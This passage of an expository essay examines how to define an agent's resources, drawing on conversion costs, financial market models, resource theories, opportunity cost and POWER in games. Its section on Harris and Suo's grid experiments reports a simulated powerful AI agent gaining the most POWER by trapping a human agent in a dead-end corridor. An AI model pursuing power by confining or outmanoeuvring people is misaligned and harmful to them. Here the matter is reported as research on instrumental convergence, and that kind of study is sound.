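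The same ordering appears in *A Few Notes on Formal Balls* (Goubault-Larrecq and Ng, 2016), a pure mathematics paper. It studies pairs of a centre x and a radius r, and orders two pairs (x, r) and (y, s) by whether d(x, y) ≤ r − s, where d is a distance. The paper does not discuss resources, but it suggests a useful way to picture them. If a robot can drive in any direction across a plain, its fuel determines the radius of the circle it can reach. One state is at least as good as another if its circle contains the other's.

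In the earlier example of the robot that moves between a depot, a bridge and a mine, driving from the depot to the bridge uses one unit of fuel, so (depot, 2) is at least as good as (bridge, 1). The reverse isn't true, because the robot can't get from the bridge back to the depot and still have two units. Being at the bridge therefore counts for no more than the fuel it takes to get there. But the robot can reach the same three places from either state, so if no goal gives it a use for leftover fuel, the two states are equally good and the test is stricter than it needs to be.

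### Two depots

Suppose that two depots are 10 units of fuel apart, and that each has a furnace that burns one unit an hour. For several states, the table gives the longest time that an agent could run either furnace if it used all its fuel for that purpose:

| State | Hours at depot 1 | Hours at depot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (depot 1, 100) | 100 | 90 |
| (depot 2, 90) | 80 | 90 |
| (depot 2, 95) | 85 | 95 |
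| (depot 2, 110) | 100 | 110 |

Having 100 units at depot 1 is better than having 90 at depot 2. An agent that wants to run the furnace at depot 2 does equally well with either, and one that wants to run the furnace at depot 1 can run it for 20 more hours. But we can't rank 100 units at depot 1 against 95 at depot 2 without knowing which furnace the agent wants to run. The same is true for any amount at depot 2 between 90 and 110. This range is 20 units wide, which is the amount used up by a round trip.

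Being at depot 2 instead of depot 1 is therefore worth at most 10 units of fuel to any agent, because the agent could travel there using 10 units. That is 10 per cent of a stock of 100 units and 1 per cent of a stock of 1,000. An observer who knows how much fuel an agent has, but not which depot it is at, will misjudge its situation by the equivalent of at most 10 units of fuel.

This limit is in units of stock, and a small difference in stock can make a large difference to a goal. If a batch of pottery at depot 2 needs 95 hours of firing and is ruined by anything less, an agent with 100 units at depot 1 can't produce the batch.

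The limit applies directly to the goal when the agent's aim is to keep its total costs down. Li, Li and He (2026), in *Compressing Value Predictions for Learning-Augmented Metrical Task Systems*, consider an agent that receives one task after another. In each round, it sees what the task would cost in every state, chooses a state, and pays for the task and for moving there. Let w(a) be the lowest possible cost of all the remaining tasks for an agent that starts in state a. Then, for any two states,

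|w(a) − w(b)| ≤ d(a, b)

where d(a, b) is the cost of moving between them, which is the same in both directions. An agent at a can copy the best plan for an agent at b, and by the triangle inequality its first move will cost at most d(a, b) more. So a repair van that starts the year at the wrong one of two garages, 10 units apart, will pay at most 10 more by the end of it, whatever jobs come in.

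### Cheap, costly and impossible changes

How we should count a configuration depends on how its conversion cost compares with the stock:

| Changing the configuration is | Example | How to count the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | The robot's lamp, or depots 10 units apart for an agent with 1,000 | Ignore it |
| Costly | The same depots for an agent with 50 | Count it as stock, up to its conversion cost |
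| Impossible | The bank of a river that nobody can cross | Treat it as a separate resource |

Ignoring low-cost changes is safe for an observer who wants to know how well placed an agent is at one moment, but less safe for the agent, which must repeatedly decide where to go. Small mistakes about position may add to its losses every round. Li and colleagues study an agent that knows the exact future cost w for only a few "landmark" states and estimates it for the rest from their distances to the landmarks. If every state is within 3 units of a landmark, the agent's extra cost over 100 rounds could be as much as 2 × 99 × 3 = 594 units. For states in a line with few landmarks, they prove that every method using fixed landmarks has a worst-case loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

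The cost of converting to a configuration limits what that configuration is worth, even if the agent benefits from it repeatedly. Suppose a bridge saves an agent 2 units per crossing and the agent will cross 1,000 times, saving 2,000 units in total. If the agent could build such a bridge for 30 units, already having one is worth only 30, because without it the agent would need just 30 more units to put itself in the same position. The agent therefore has no reason to spend more than 30 units fighting over an existing bridge.

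One agent may easily make a change that another lacks the resources to make. An agent with 20 units of stock can't build the bridge. A gift of 30 units would still make up for not having a bridge, but that is more than the agent owns, so it can't cross the river unless it finds more stock.

When a change really is impossible, κ is infinite and no amount of stock makes up for the wrong configuration. Goubault-Larrecq and Ng allow distances to be infinite, and to differ between the two directions. In one of their examples, the distance from x to y on a line is y − x if y is ahead of x, and infinite if y is behind. We can think of this as a one-way road on which a car burns one unit of fuel per kilometre. A car at kilometre x with r units can get as far as x + r. Their ordering then works out as follows:

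(x, r) is at least as good as (y, s) if x ≤ y and x + r ≥ y + s

A car at kilometre 0 with 100 units of fuel has more options than a car at kilometre 10 with 90. Both can reach kilometre 100, but only the car at kilometre 0 can still visit the first ten kilometres. A car at kilometre 20 with 100 units can go farther than either, but we can't rank it above them because it can never reach kilometre 5, however much fuel its driver buys. Describing an agent's options on this road always takes both its position and its fuel, and a large stock of fuel doesn't make position less important.

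### When the two directions cost different amounts

Most changes can be reversed, but cost more in one direction than the other. Suppose building a workshop on an empty site costs 50 units, and demolishing it and clearing the site costs 5. An empty site with 100 units is at least as good as a workshop with 50 or less. A workshop with 105 or more is at least as good as the empty site with 100. If the workshop comes with between 50 and 105 units, which is better depends on whether the agent wants a workshop.

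So the workshop is worth up to 50 to an agent that wants one, and as little as −5 to an agent that wants the site for something else. In general, the value of having configuration c′ instead of c lies between −κ(c′, c) and κ(c, c′).

Now suppose that the agent can sell the bricks and timber, so that demolition brings in 20 units more than it costs. The conversion cost from workshop to empty site is then −20, and the workshop is worth between 20 and 50. Any agent that can demolish it can get the 20 whatever its goals, as if it had 20 more units of stock. The other 30 is worth something only to agents with a use for a workshop. A single object can therefore be partly a stock and partly a configuration.

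Converting a good can have a negative cost in one direction, but the total cost of a round trip can't be negative. If an agent could build a workshop for 50, demolish it for 5 and sell the materials for 60, it would gain 5 each time and could repeat this forever. The agent's stock would then no longer limit what the agent could do, so it would no longer be a resource.

### Fees that grow with the stock

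In the depot example, the trip uses 10 units of fuel however much the agent has, so an agent with plenty of fuel can ignore the loss. In currency exchange, the fee is usually a percentage of the amount exchanged. Yuri Kabanov introduced a model of such markets in 1999. In the version used in *Explicit characterization of the super-replication strategy in financial markets*, the fee for each exchange is a fixed proportion of its value, and that proportion may depend on the direction of the exchange. One portfolio is at least as good as another if subtracting the second from the first leaves a solvent portfolio. According to *An algorithm for calculating the set of superhedging portfolios* (2011), a portfolio is solvent if a trader could exchange it, at current prices, for holdings with no debts.

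For example, suppose that a euro and a dollar have the same value, and that converting either into the other carries a fee of 2 per cent of the amount bought. Then 102 euros are at least as good as 100 dollars, because they are just enough to buy 100 dollars and cover the fee. But we can't rank 102 euros against 101 dollars, because neither is enough to buy the other. Buying 101 dollars would take 103.02 euros, and buying 102 euros would take 104.04 dollars.

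A trader with a million times as much money faces the same percentage costs, so the currency matters as much to a rich trader as to a poor one, relative to their wealth. The configuration of a large stock can therefore be ignored only when the conversion cost grows more slowly than the stock.

*Well-posedness of behavioral singular stochastic control problems* (2025) adds to Kabanov's model the condition that no portfolio except the empty one is solvent both as it stands and with every holding and debt reversed. Exchanging one portfolio for a different one and later reversing the exchange therefore leaves the trader with less money, as in Wentworth's remark about buildings.

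### A different commodity in every place

Economists' standard way of dealing with location is to make it part of the definition of a commodity, without mentioning conversion costs. In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Gerard Debreu (1975) explains that a commodity is a good or service with particular physical characteristics, delivered at a particular date and place, if a particular event occurs. Fuel at depot 1 and fuel at depot 2 are then different commodities, even if they are chemically identical. So are fuel today and fuel tomorrow, which accounts for the time lost in moving. An umbrella delivered only if it rains is also a different commodity from one delivered only if it doesn't.

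Transport becomes a kind of production. A producer's plan lists quantities, negative for inputs and positive for outputs. A tanker that burns a tenth of its load on the way carries out the plan (−100, +90), using up 100 units of fuel at the origin to make 90 units of fuel at the destination.

Under this approach, position would no longer be a separate part of the state, and everything would be a stock. This is exact, but ten goods in 100 places on 365 days would make 365,000 commodities, whereas Wentworth hoped to find a few variables that determine an agent's long-term options. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) calls the commodity space the most primitive concept of the theory, and the first step in constructing it is to list all the commodities in the economy. Making that list is the hard part for someone trying to find out what the resources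 are in an unfamiliar world.

In a market, prices make up for the length of the list, since they let us add up everything an agent has as a single sum of money. They also reflect what is lost in conversion. If a tanker burns a tenth of its load, fuel at depot 2 can be at most a ninth more expensive than fuel at depot 1. At any higher price, hauliers would profit by shipping more until the difference shrank. But a robot alone on an empty planet has no market prices to go by, although it still has to burn fuel to get from one place to another. And if nothing can travel between two places, fuel in one is a different resource from fuel in the other for anyone who needs fuel in both, as Debreu's definition implies.

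### Defining resources by what can become what

Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, start with conversions. Their theory consists of a collection of resources, the transformations that turn some into others, and rules for combining them. In many of their examples, an agent can carry out certain operations for free and as often as it likes, and the resources are the things outside this free set. If the free operations are compass-and-straightedge constructions, for example, a sheet of paper that already has a circle and a square of the same area on it is a valuable resource, because nobody can draw that pair with these tools. A circle by itself isn't, because anyone can draw one.

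This matches the treatment of easy and impossible changes, and shows that what counts as a resource depends on which operations are free. To someone with better instruments, the circle and square would be worth no more than the paper.

Coecke and colleagues argue that the ordering of resources is more fundamental than any measure of them. If neither of two states can be converted into the other, one measure may favour the first and another the second without either being wrong. In the depot example, 100 units at depot 1 rank above 95 units at depot 2 when measured by hours at depot 1, but below them when measured by hours at depot 2. POWER and empowerment each give a single number, so they always rank one state above the other or tie them. The result depends on the chosen distribution of goals for POWER and on the agent's sensor for empowerment. Tarsney likewise finds that options can't always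 be ranked by power.

Fritz took the theory further in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015). A "monotone" is a numerical score that never rises when an agent converts one thing into another. The paper shows that x can become y exactly when every monotone scores x at least as high as y. If x can become y, the scores must be ordered this way by the definition of a monotone. Conversely, one monotone assigns 1 to everything that can become y and 0 to everything else. It assigns 1 to y itself, so if x scores at least as high as y, x can become y.

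State (c, r) is at least as good as (c′, r′) for every goal if and only if the agent can convert (c, r) into (c′, r′). If it can't, (c′, r′) is better for the goal of being in exactly that state. That goal may be odd, as with the robot that only wants two units of fuel left over at the depot. We may be able to rank more states if we consider only sensible goals.

Fritz points out that in practice it is hard to find a small set of easily calculated scores that together determine the ordering. For the depots, two are enough: the fuel the agent would have left after going to depot 1, and the fuel it would have left after going to depot 2. A map with n places has n such scores, r − κ(c, p) for each place p. If every journey uses little fuel compared with the stock, all n scores are close to r, so r alone can be used in place of them.

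Fritz also asks how many copies of one thing an agent needs, on average, to make one copy of another when it converts a great many. Suppose a trip between the depots uses up 10 units whatever the load. Then 100 units at depot 1 become 90 at depot 2, or 0.9 for each unit the agent started with. With 1,000 units the rate is 0.99, and it keeps approaching 1 as the load grows. For euros and dollars, the rate stays at about 0.98 however much the trader exchanges. Conversion rates therefore show which losses become negligible when an agent converts large amounts.

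The theory of convertibility doesn't replace the definition by long-term options, because it doesn't try to separate resources from other things. Fritz treats everything as a "resource object", including waste and pollution. His example is lead, which is useful in batteries but poisonous, so it isn't clear whether having some is good or bad. He also acknowledges that treating convertibility as yes or no is too crude for many purposes. Suppose the trip between the depots burns 5 units in calm weather and 15 against the wind, with equal probability. The average is still 10, but an agent with 100 units at depot 1 can only be sure of arriving with 85. We can no longer rank its state above 90 units at depot 2, because a goal that requires 90 units there would fail half the time.

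### Paying for what can't be undone

The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "asset specificity" for how much of an asset's value its owner would lose by putting it to another use or selling it to another user. In the workshop example, 30 of the 50 units put into the workshop are specific to it, because scrapping it recovers only 20.

Williamson studied how this affects bargaining. Suppose that the workshop's only possible customer is a nearby mine. Before building, the owner can refuse any contract that returns less than 50. Once the workshop is standing, the mine's managers can push for a worse deal, because the owner would rather accept anything over 20 than tear it down. For this reason, firms often merge, or sign long contracts before they build. If we included this in the definition by long-term options, a conversion cost would no longer be a fixed fact about an agent's surroundings.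 The 20 units depend on what someone else will pay for bricks, and the owner's options after building depend on what the mine's managers offer.

Other economists have calculated the value of waiting. Suppose an agent has an empty site and will find out in a year whether it needs a workshop, which takes 50 units to build. The workshop is equally likely to be needed, and worth 120 units to the agent, or not needed, and worth only 20 units as scrap. Building now has an expected gain of ½ × 120 + ½ × 20 − 50 = 20. If the agent waits, it will build only if it needs the workshop, so its expected gain is ½ × (120 − 50) = 35. Waiting is better by 15, even though building now is also profitable.

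The 15 units are the option value of the empty site. They equal the one-half chance that the agent won't need the workshop, multiplied by the 30 units it couldn't get back. If the scrap were worth the full 50, both plans would have an expected gain of 35, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this reasoning into a general theory of investment in the 1990s. The theory also accounts for what the agent loses by waiting. If the agent expected to earn more than 15 units from the workshop during the first year, it should build straight away.

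The conversion-cost ordering ranks an empty site with 50 units above a workshop with none, since the agent can turn the site into the workshop but can't then get all its money back. The ordering doesn't measure the size of the difference, which depends on how likely the agent is to want each option. If the chance of needing the workshop were 90 per cent, the option value would fall from 15 to 3.

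Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made the basic argument in 1974 about decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley. If people might later learn that the valley is worth more undeveloped, they should require more than a positive expected return before developing it, even if they don't mind risk. Unlike the workshop, a flooded valley may be impossible to restore at any price. The possible loss is then the value of the wild valley, which could be far more than the cost of the dam.

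## What else must a thing satisfy to be a resource?

Wentworth defines a resource as whatever determines an agent's long-term options. That includes fuel and money, but it also seems to include the speed of light, the weather and a rival's army, which also affect what the agent can do in the far future. Hardly anyone would call the last three the agent's resources, and an observer who expected the agent to accumulate them would make bad predictions.

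### Physics, weather and armies

The speed of light is the easiest to exclude. It affects how much the agent can do with a unit of fuel, but a resource has to differ between states that offer different options, and the speed of light is the same in every state.

Suppose a storm may permanently wash away the road between the bridge and the mine. A robot at the depot with two units of fuel can end up in three places if the road survives, but in only two if it doesn't. The condition of the road therefore belongs in the summary f(X), the information about the present that still matters in the far future. But the robot can't stop the storm or repair the road, so it has nothing to compete for. We can exclude the road's condition by requiring that a resource be something the agent can influence.

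Whether something meets this condition depends on the agent, since a robot with a shovel and enough gravel could rebuild the road. An agent can also influence something without being able to get more of it. The robot can't refuel, but it decides when to burn the fuel it has.

A rival's army varies in size, and the agent can influence it by fighting, but the agent wants it to be smaller. Requiring that more of a resource be better would exclude the army, but not the number of soldiers the rival has lost. The agent wants that number to be higher, but it can't spend the rival's losses on anything else, as it could with money.

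### The measuring-stick problem

Wentworth arrived at similar conditions in 2022 while working on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste something it could have used. Suppose someone will pay a dollar to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, a dollar to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a dollar to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three trades, they have the pizza they started with and three dollars less. To be sure of avoiding such losses, they need to rank the toppings without going in a circle. A utility function can then represent this ranking by giving each topping a number.

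The argument relies on two properties of money. One is that more is better. If the person wanted to get rid of their money, trading in circles would help them do it.

Payments must also add up. Suppose the person pays for each swap by turning a three-position dial one step clockwise. After three swaps, both the pizza and the dial are back where they started, so the person has lost nothing. Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick of utility" because amounts of money add up as lengths along a straight line do.

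Some readers took this to mean that twice as much money must be twice as good, and objected that money matters less to people the more they have. Others replied that the argument doesn't need the value of money to rise in proportion to the amount. A millionaire may hardly notice the loss of three dollars, but still ends up with the same pizza and less money.

Another reader asked why the example needs money, since anyone can see that the preferences are circular. Wentworth's reason is that we can always invent a goal that fits an agent's behaviour. Someone might care about the whole history of their pizzas and gladly pay for an interesting one. The lost dollars rule out the more specific claim that the person cares about the topping and would rather have more money than less. People dispute whether any theorem extends this kind of reasoning to expected utility. EJT argues in *There are no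 coherence theorems* that none does, partly because an agent may avoid such losses even if it can't rank some options.

Wentworth asks how to recognize a measuring stick when nobody has told us what works like money. He wants a program that could find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, without first knowing which parts of the simulation are agents. We could then search for agents by looking for things that don't waste those resources. A definition based on an agent's long-term options isn't enough by itself for such a program, because it assumes that we have already found the agent.

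### Many decisions with a shared budget

Wentworth proposed a solution in *Distributed Decisions*. He starts with a company whose employees make many decisions in different places, rather than with a single agent. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know how station 13 on the company's assembly line in Shenzhen works. But if spending at the station rises by 10 cents per item, the cashier will have to charge customers about 10 cents more. If the line shuts down for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops will have to sell 10,000 fewer.

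Thousands of details at the factory therefore affect the shops only through a few totals, mainly the money spent and the number of items made. Wentworth suggests that these totals are the resources. More generally, when many local decisions affect one another through a small summary, the resources are roughly the parts of that summary that the decisions can change.

A resource must be something that decisions can change. Someone who examines the concrete in a shop's walls learns something about the concrete in the factory's walls, so this information is also common to both places. But neither the cashier nor the factory staff can change the general properties of concrete, so Wentworth doesn't count these properties as resources. The same restriction excludes the speed of light and, for a robot that can't repair roads, the storm.

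This lets us apply the pizza argument within the company. Suppose the marketing department pays $1,000 to replace advertisement A with B, $1,000 to replace B with C, and $1,000 to replace C with A. The company is showing the same advertisement as before but has to recover $3,000, or 30 cents on each of 10,000 items. We can call this a waste without knowing which advertisement is best.

Avoiding waste in every department doesn't guarantee that the company uses its resources well. As *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* points out, each decision can be the best response to the others even though a different combination would be better. For example, the factory and the repair shops might both save money by switching to a new type of screw, but only if they switch together. If each decides alone, both may keep the old one.

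### Does the summary add up?

We know that the company's costs add up because accountants add them. To find resources in an unfamiliar world, Wentworth needs another reason to expect the summaries connecting distant decisions to be sums. He gives one in *Maxent and Abstractions Current Best Arguments*. "Maxent" is short for "maximum entropy", and a maximum-entropy distribution is the most uncertain set of probabilities that agrees with given facts, such as the average energy of the molecules in a gas.

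Let X be all the low-level details of a system and H its high-level summary. Wentworth expects that in most real cases, the probabilities of the details, given the summary, will have roughly the form

P(X | H) = (1/Z) × P(X) × exp(λ(H) · Σ fᵢ)

Here P(X) is the probability of the details before we know the summary, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each fᵢ depends on one variable in the system and its direct causes, and λ(H) determines how much weight the fᵢ have. Only the sum Σ fᵢ connects the details to the summary. In a simple gas, for example, fᵢ is the energy of one molecule, the sum is the total energy, and the temperature determines λ.

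Wentworth gives two partial arguments for this form. One uses his Telephone Theorem, according to which only conserved information survives many steps. Each step mixes several possible earlier messages, and mixing increases uncertainty or leaves it the same. So after many steps, we should be as uncertain as the conserved quantities allow, which gives a maximum-entropy distribution. Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy, though he has checked the result by computer for small systems. The argument also assumes that the information travels along a single line, so it can't show that the conserved quantities are sums of contributions from different places.

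The other argument does produce a sum. Wentworth imagines repeatedly choosing one variable and drawing a new value for it, given the current values of the rest. Suppose a hundred thermometers hang in a room. If we redraw one reading at a time, the individual errors soon change, but the average reading hardly does, because the other ninety-nine readings preserve it at each step. Only information stored in many places survives. If this information is much smaller than the whole system, Wentworth can use a generalized version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which concerns when a small summary can capture everything relevant in a large set of data. The theorem implies that the summary is a sum of local contributions, apart from a relatively small number of exceptional variables.

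Wentworth acknowledges that these exceptions are a weakness. He also doesn't know whether this method finds the same summaries as the Telephone Theorem in realistic cases, where information is only approximately conserved. The two methods agree if information is perfectly conserved over an infinite distance.

Even a complete proof would not show that the total is a resource. We can add up the thermometers' readings to find the temperature, but nobody can use up the total. The pizza argument needs a quantity that falls by a definite amount each time the agent makes a trade. The fact that evidence from different places adds up doesn't imply that the amounts different decisions use also add up. Wentworth treats decisions as a type of local variable, so his argument may cover both, but someone would still have to show that the sum records what each decision uses. A reader who summarized *Distributed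 Decisions* described additivity across decisions as an open problem.

### Things that aren't used up

The same reader found it odd to call a well-preserved summary a resource, because people use resources up, whereas the summaries in Wentworth's theory are supposed to last. As a possible answer, the reader suggested that spent money isn't destroyed but passes to somebody else.

This works for money but not for fuel. A better answer is that spending a resource must make a lasting difference to the agent's options, even if the resource itself disappears. If a robot that can't refuel burns one unit of fuel, it will have one unit less than it otherwise would at every later time until it runs out, and some places may remain out of reach forever. By contrast, a robot with a solar panel soon replaces the charge it uses, so its present charge has no lasting effect.

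The reader also wondered whether knowledge is more fundamental than money. Someone who wants a house needs money, but first they need to know how to get it. Another reader imagined a person who is brilliant at designing things, raising funds and working with others, but hasn't yet acquired anything or met anyone. This person is very likely to succeed at their next project, so it seems strange to say they have no resources.

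Such knowledge increases a person's long-term options, and they can gain more of it by studying. But it doesn't add up across decisions as money does. An engineer who uses a design to build one bridge can use it again for the next, and a second copy of the design wouldn't help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model represents technology as a token that an agent can't give to two regions at once, which is reasonable for a machine but not for a design. Knowledge is therefore a resource under the long-term options definition, but it can't serve as a measuring stick.

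One of Wentworth's readers uses "resource" only for things that people expend, such as dollars and fuel cells, and puts tools such as screwdrivers and light switches in a different category. Tools do eventually wear out, but the reader doesn't think of a screwdriver as having a limited number of uses. However, two people can't use one screwdriver at the same time. If a workshop has one screwdriver and an eight-hour day, its workers have eight hours of screwdriver use to divide among their jobs. These hours add up as money does, even though the screwdriver is as good at the end of the day as it was at the start.

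Wentworth replied to the reader of *Distributed Decisions* that he shared most of these confusions. He now thought that a resource must be more than a well-conserved summary, and that the missing conditions involved additivity and control or "ownership". He also admitted that his theory doesn't yet distinguish actions from observations. This matters because two places can jointly determine part of a summary. A shop's price, for instance, depends on what customers will pay and also affects what they buy. Finally, he hadn't said over what distance or time a summary has to last, and a battery's charge, for example, may last for a minute but not for a week.

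### Whose resources?

Control matters because the same stock can help or harm an agent depending on who has it. Suppose a robot at the depot has two units of fuel and its goals concern only where it ends up. With three possible destinations, its POWER is 0.75. A rival who can permanently block the bridge is one step away from it. If the rival has no fuel, the robot's POWER stays at 0.75. If the rival has one unit and uses it to block the bridge, the robot can't leave the depot and its POWER falls to 0.50. This loss of 0.25 is three times the 0.08 that the robot gains from its own second unit of fuel.

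One of Wentworth's readers concluded that more resources are better for an agent only if it controls them. The reader suggested first defining "resources under your control" and then recognizing other agents' resources by analogy. This would require a definition of "you", and Wentworth hoped that his work on how agents influence distant things would help.

A thing is a resource for an agent only if the agent can decide how to use it. Legal ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since someone with a generous neighbour may be able to use a car they don't own, and someone whose bank has frozen their account can't spend the money in it.

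Even controlling more can be a disadvantage when other agents know about it. A reader discussing an article by Harris, who studies POWER in simulations, gave the example of Fred, who wants to buy a used car. Both he and the seller would accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. If Fred publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, and the seller believes him, the seller's best choice is to accept. Fred gets a better deal by giving up some of his options. If he could pay more only with a credit card, he would do better to leave it at home and let the seller know.

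Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof that an extra token never hurts doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an agent can ignore the token without anything else changing. A seller who knows about the credit card may hold out for a higher price whether or not Fred intends to use it. Harris replied that whether an agent benefits from giving up options to restrict an opponent depends on the situation.

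### POWER in games

POWER, as Turner and colleagues originally defined it, treats other agents as part of the environment. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended it to games in which each player has a randomly chosen goal and all players act at once. Turner had first considered measuring how well a player could do if everyone else did their worst, but decided that this wasn't quite right, since other people usually have goals of their own. The new definition instead takes the other players' strategies as given:

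POWER of player i = E [ highest expected reward that i can get, given the others' strategies ]

The average E is over the goals that player i might have.

Their main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so one player can gain only if another loses. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because each player's POWER is at least the average reward from their current strategy, and these averages add up to c. If someone isn't playing a best response, their POWER is higher than their average reward, so the total is higher than c.

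For example, suppose a guard chooses one of two doors to watch and a thief chooses one to try. The guard earns 1 if they choose the same door, and otherwise the thief does. If both always choose the left door, the thief could win by switching to the right door and the guard could win by staying put, so each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose at random, each can win at most half the time, and the total falls to 1.

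The commenter adamShimi thought the theorem merely formalized something obvious, because playing better in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that he hadn't found it obvious and had at first expected the total to always be constant. He was mainly pleased to have a version of POWER that could show how one player's gain becomes another's loss. adamShimi was somewhat more enthusiastic after the exchange.

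Turner said the aim was to understand competition over "resources", "whatever kind of thing that is", but the theorem doesn't identify them. The guard and the thief have nothing to spend, yet each loses POWER when the other stops being predictable. So in a game, a rise in an agent's POWER shows that it has gained a resource only if we hold the other players' strategies fixed. In constant-sum games, the players' interests are also completely opposed from the start, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why agents with unrelated goals would compete.

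### Agents with unrelated goals

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, tested agents with unrelated goals in simulated grids. One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents a powerful AI system that learns much faster. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random reward function for each agent.
2. Find the best policy for H while A moves at random.
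3. Freeze H's policy and find A's best policy against it.
4. Record how well each agent does from every combination of positions, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

The experimenters then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWERs over all combinations of positions. If the correlation is negative, combinations that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

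On a three-by-three grid, the correlation was about −0.5 when the agents had unrelated goals, even though they could share a cell and never got in each other's way. It rose to zero only when their goals were identical about a fifth of the time, and to 1 when their goals were always identical. In that last case, H did slightly better with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). An agent may therefore prefer that a more capable ally have the better position.

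Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 cells. They compared short-sighted with far-sighted agents, and agents that could share a cell with agents that blocked each other:

| Discount factor | Correlation if agents can share a cell | Correlation if agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both did worse when they were next to each other and so had a reason to keep apart. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. A had its highest POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

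When Harris tested a single far-sighted agent in the maze, its POWER was highest near the centre. That agent could get from any cell to any other, however, so at γ = 0.99, moving one step could change its POWER by at most 0.01. But if A can keep H in the corridor indefinitely, H can't make up for a bad position by waiting, so A's position at the mouth of the corridor can matter in the long run.

Harris regards these experiments as direct evidence for instrumental convergence. The evidence is limited because the design builds in some of the conflict. Each reward function gives a separate random score to every combination of the two positions, so H usually cares where A is. If H cared only about its own position and the two could share a cell, A's position would make no difference to H. H also can't adapt once A has learned, so its score measures how well an outdated policy works rather than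 the best H could do. Neither agent has any fuel or money, so the experiments test competition for positions.

Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's article that it is a mistake to think of the rewards used in training an AI system as its goals. The warning doesn't affect Harris's results, because his programs calculated the best policy for each reward function directly.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a more recent measure that accounts for people's limited rationality, social norms, and the variety of goals people might have. It is meant to guide AI systems that would deliberately increase people's power. Including limited rationality makes sense for a measure of control, because an option does someone little good if they would never think of it.

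### Opportunity cost

A rival definition, based on opportunity cost, comes from ordinary decision theory and doesn't mention the far future. The opportunity cost of using something is what the agent gives up by not using it for something else. On this definition, a thing is a resource if it is useful for several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others.

This agrees with several of the earlier conclusions. An agent can't spend the speed of light, a storm or its rival's losses, so none of them is a resource. Knowledge isn't one either, because using it for one purpose doesn't prevent the agent from using it for another. Fuel that an agent has no possible use for has no opportunity cost, just as a second unit of fuel doesn't increase the options of a robot at the bridge.

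The definitions disagree about other things. The middle column of the table lists the conditions for a measuring stick, which are that the agent can influence the thing, that more is better and that amounts add up across decisions:

| Thing | Changes long-term options | Works as a measuring stick | Has an opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that the robot can't replace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
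| Charge in a battery that soon refills | No | Yes, until it refills | Yes, until it refills |
| A design for a bridge | Yes | No | No |
| Being at a crossroads with no way back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fuel in a rival's tank | Yes | No | Not for the robot |

An agent can use the crossroads to reach either of two towns, but not both. Being at the crossroads is therefore a resource by the opportunity-cost definition, even though it doesn't come in amounts. Like Wentworth's definition, this one doesn't limit resources to stocks. To exclude the crossroads, we would have to add the condition that a resource comes in amounts that can be added together.

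The opportunity-cost definition also implies that we can use resources to measure how efficiently an agent pursues its intermediate goals, but not how efficiently it pursues everything it cares about. If a chess robot pays twice the usual price for a book, it has wasted money, because it could have spent the difference on a tutor. But if winning at chess is all it wants, and it has just won its last game, it would make no sense to criticize it for having no money left, because it has no other goal that the money could have served.

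Opportunity cost is especially useful for predicting conflict if we extend it from one agent to several. Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Fuel is rival, so two agents with different goals may fight over it. They could both have the same bridge design, unless one gains by keeping it secret. But a thing can have an opportunity cost for its owner without being worth fighting over. A person who uses an hour for gardening can't use it for reading, but nobody else can use that hour unless they can get the person to work for them.

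## Do resources depend on what the agent wants and can do?

A robot without an engine can't use fuel, and a robot that will never want to leave its depot doesn't need any. Neither has a reason to compete for fuel, but Wentworth's definition counts it as a resource for the second robot and not the first. This is because an agent's long-term options depend on its abilities but not on its goals. Fuel adds nothing to the first robot's options, but it widens the second robot's, even though that robot won't try to get it.

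### What an agent can do

Iron ore is only heavy rock to people who can't smelt it. The economist Erich Zimmermann's "functional" interpretation of resources accounts for this kind of dependence. Hill (1990), in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth*, expands it into a theory in which technology defines both resources, which are useful to people, and "resistances", which get in the way of what they want. An innovation can turn a resistance into a resource. For example, a fast river may be only an obstacle to a village until someone there can build a water wheel. Hill concludes that technological progress makes unlimited growth possible. That seems to go further than the point about ore, since learning to smelt makes the rock useful but doesn't create more of it.

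The definition by long-term options classifies ore the same way. Suppose a village needs both ore and a furnace to make steel tools. Neither gives it new options alone, so each is a resource only for a village that has the other or can get it. If the villagers could learn to build a furnace within ten years, their ore already gives them more options over fifty years. So an agent's present abilities, like its present position, matter less over a long horizon, provided it can learn what it needs. Bostrom similarly assumes an agent with mature technology when he claims that matter and energy would serve almost any goal.

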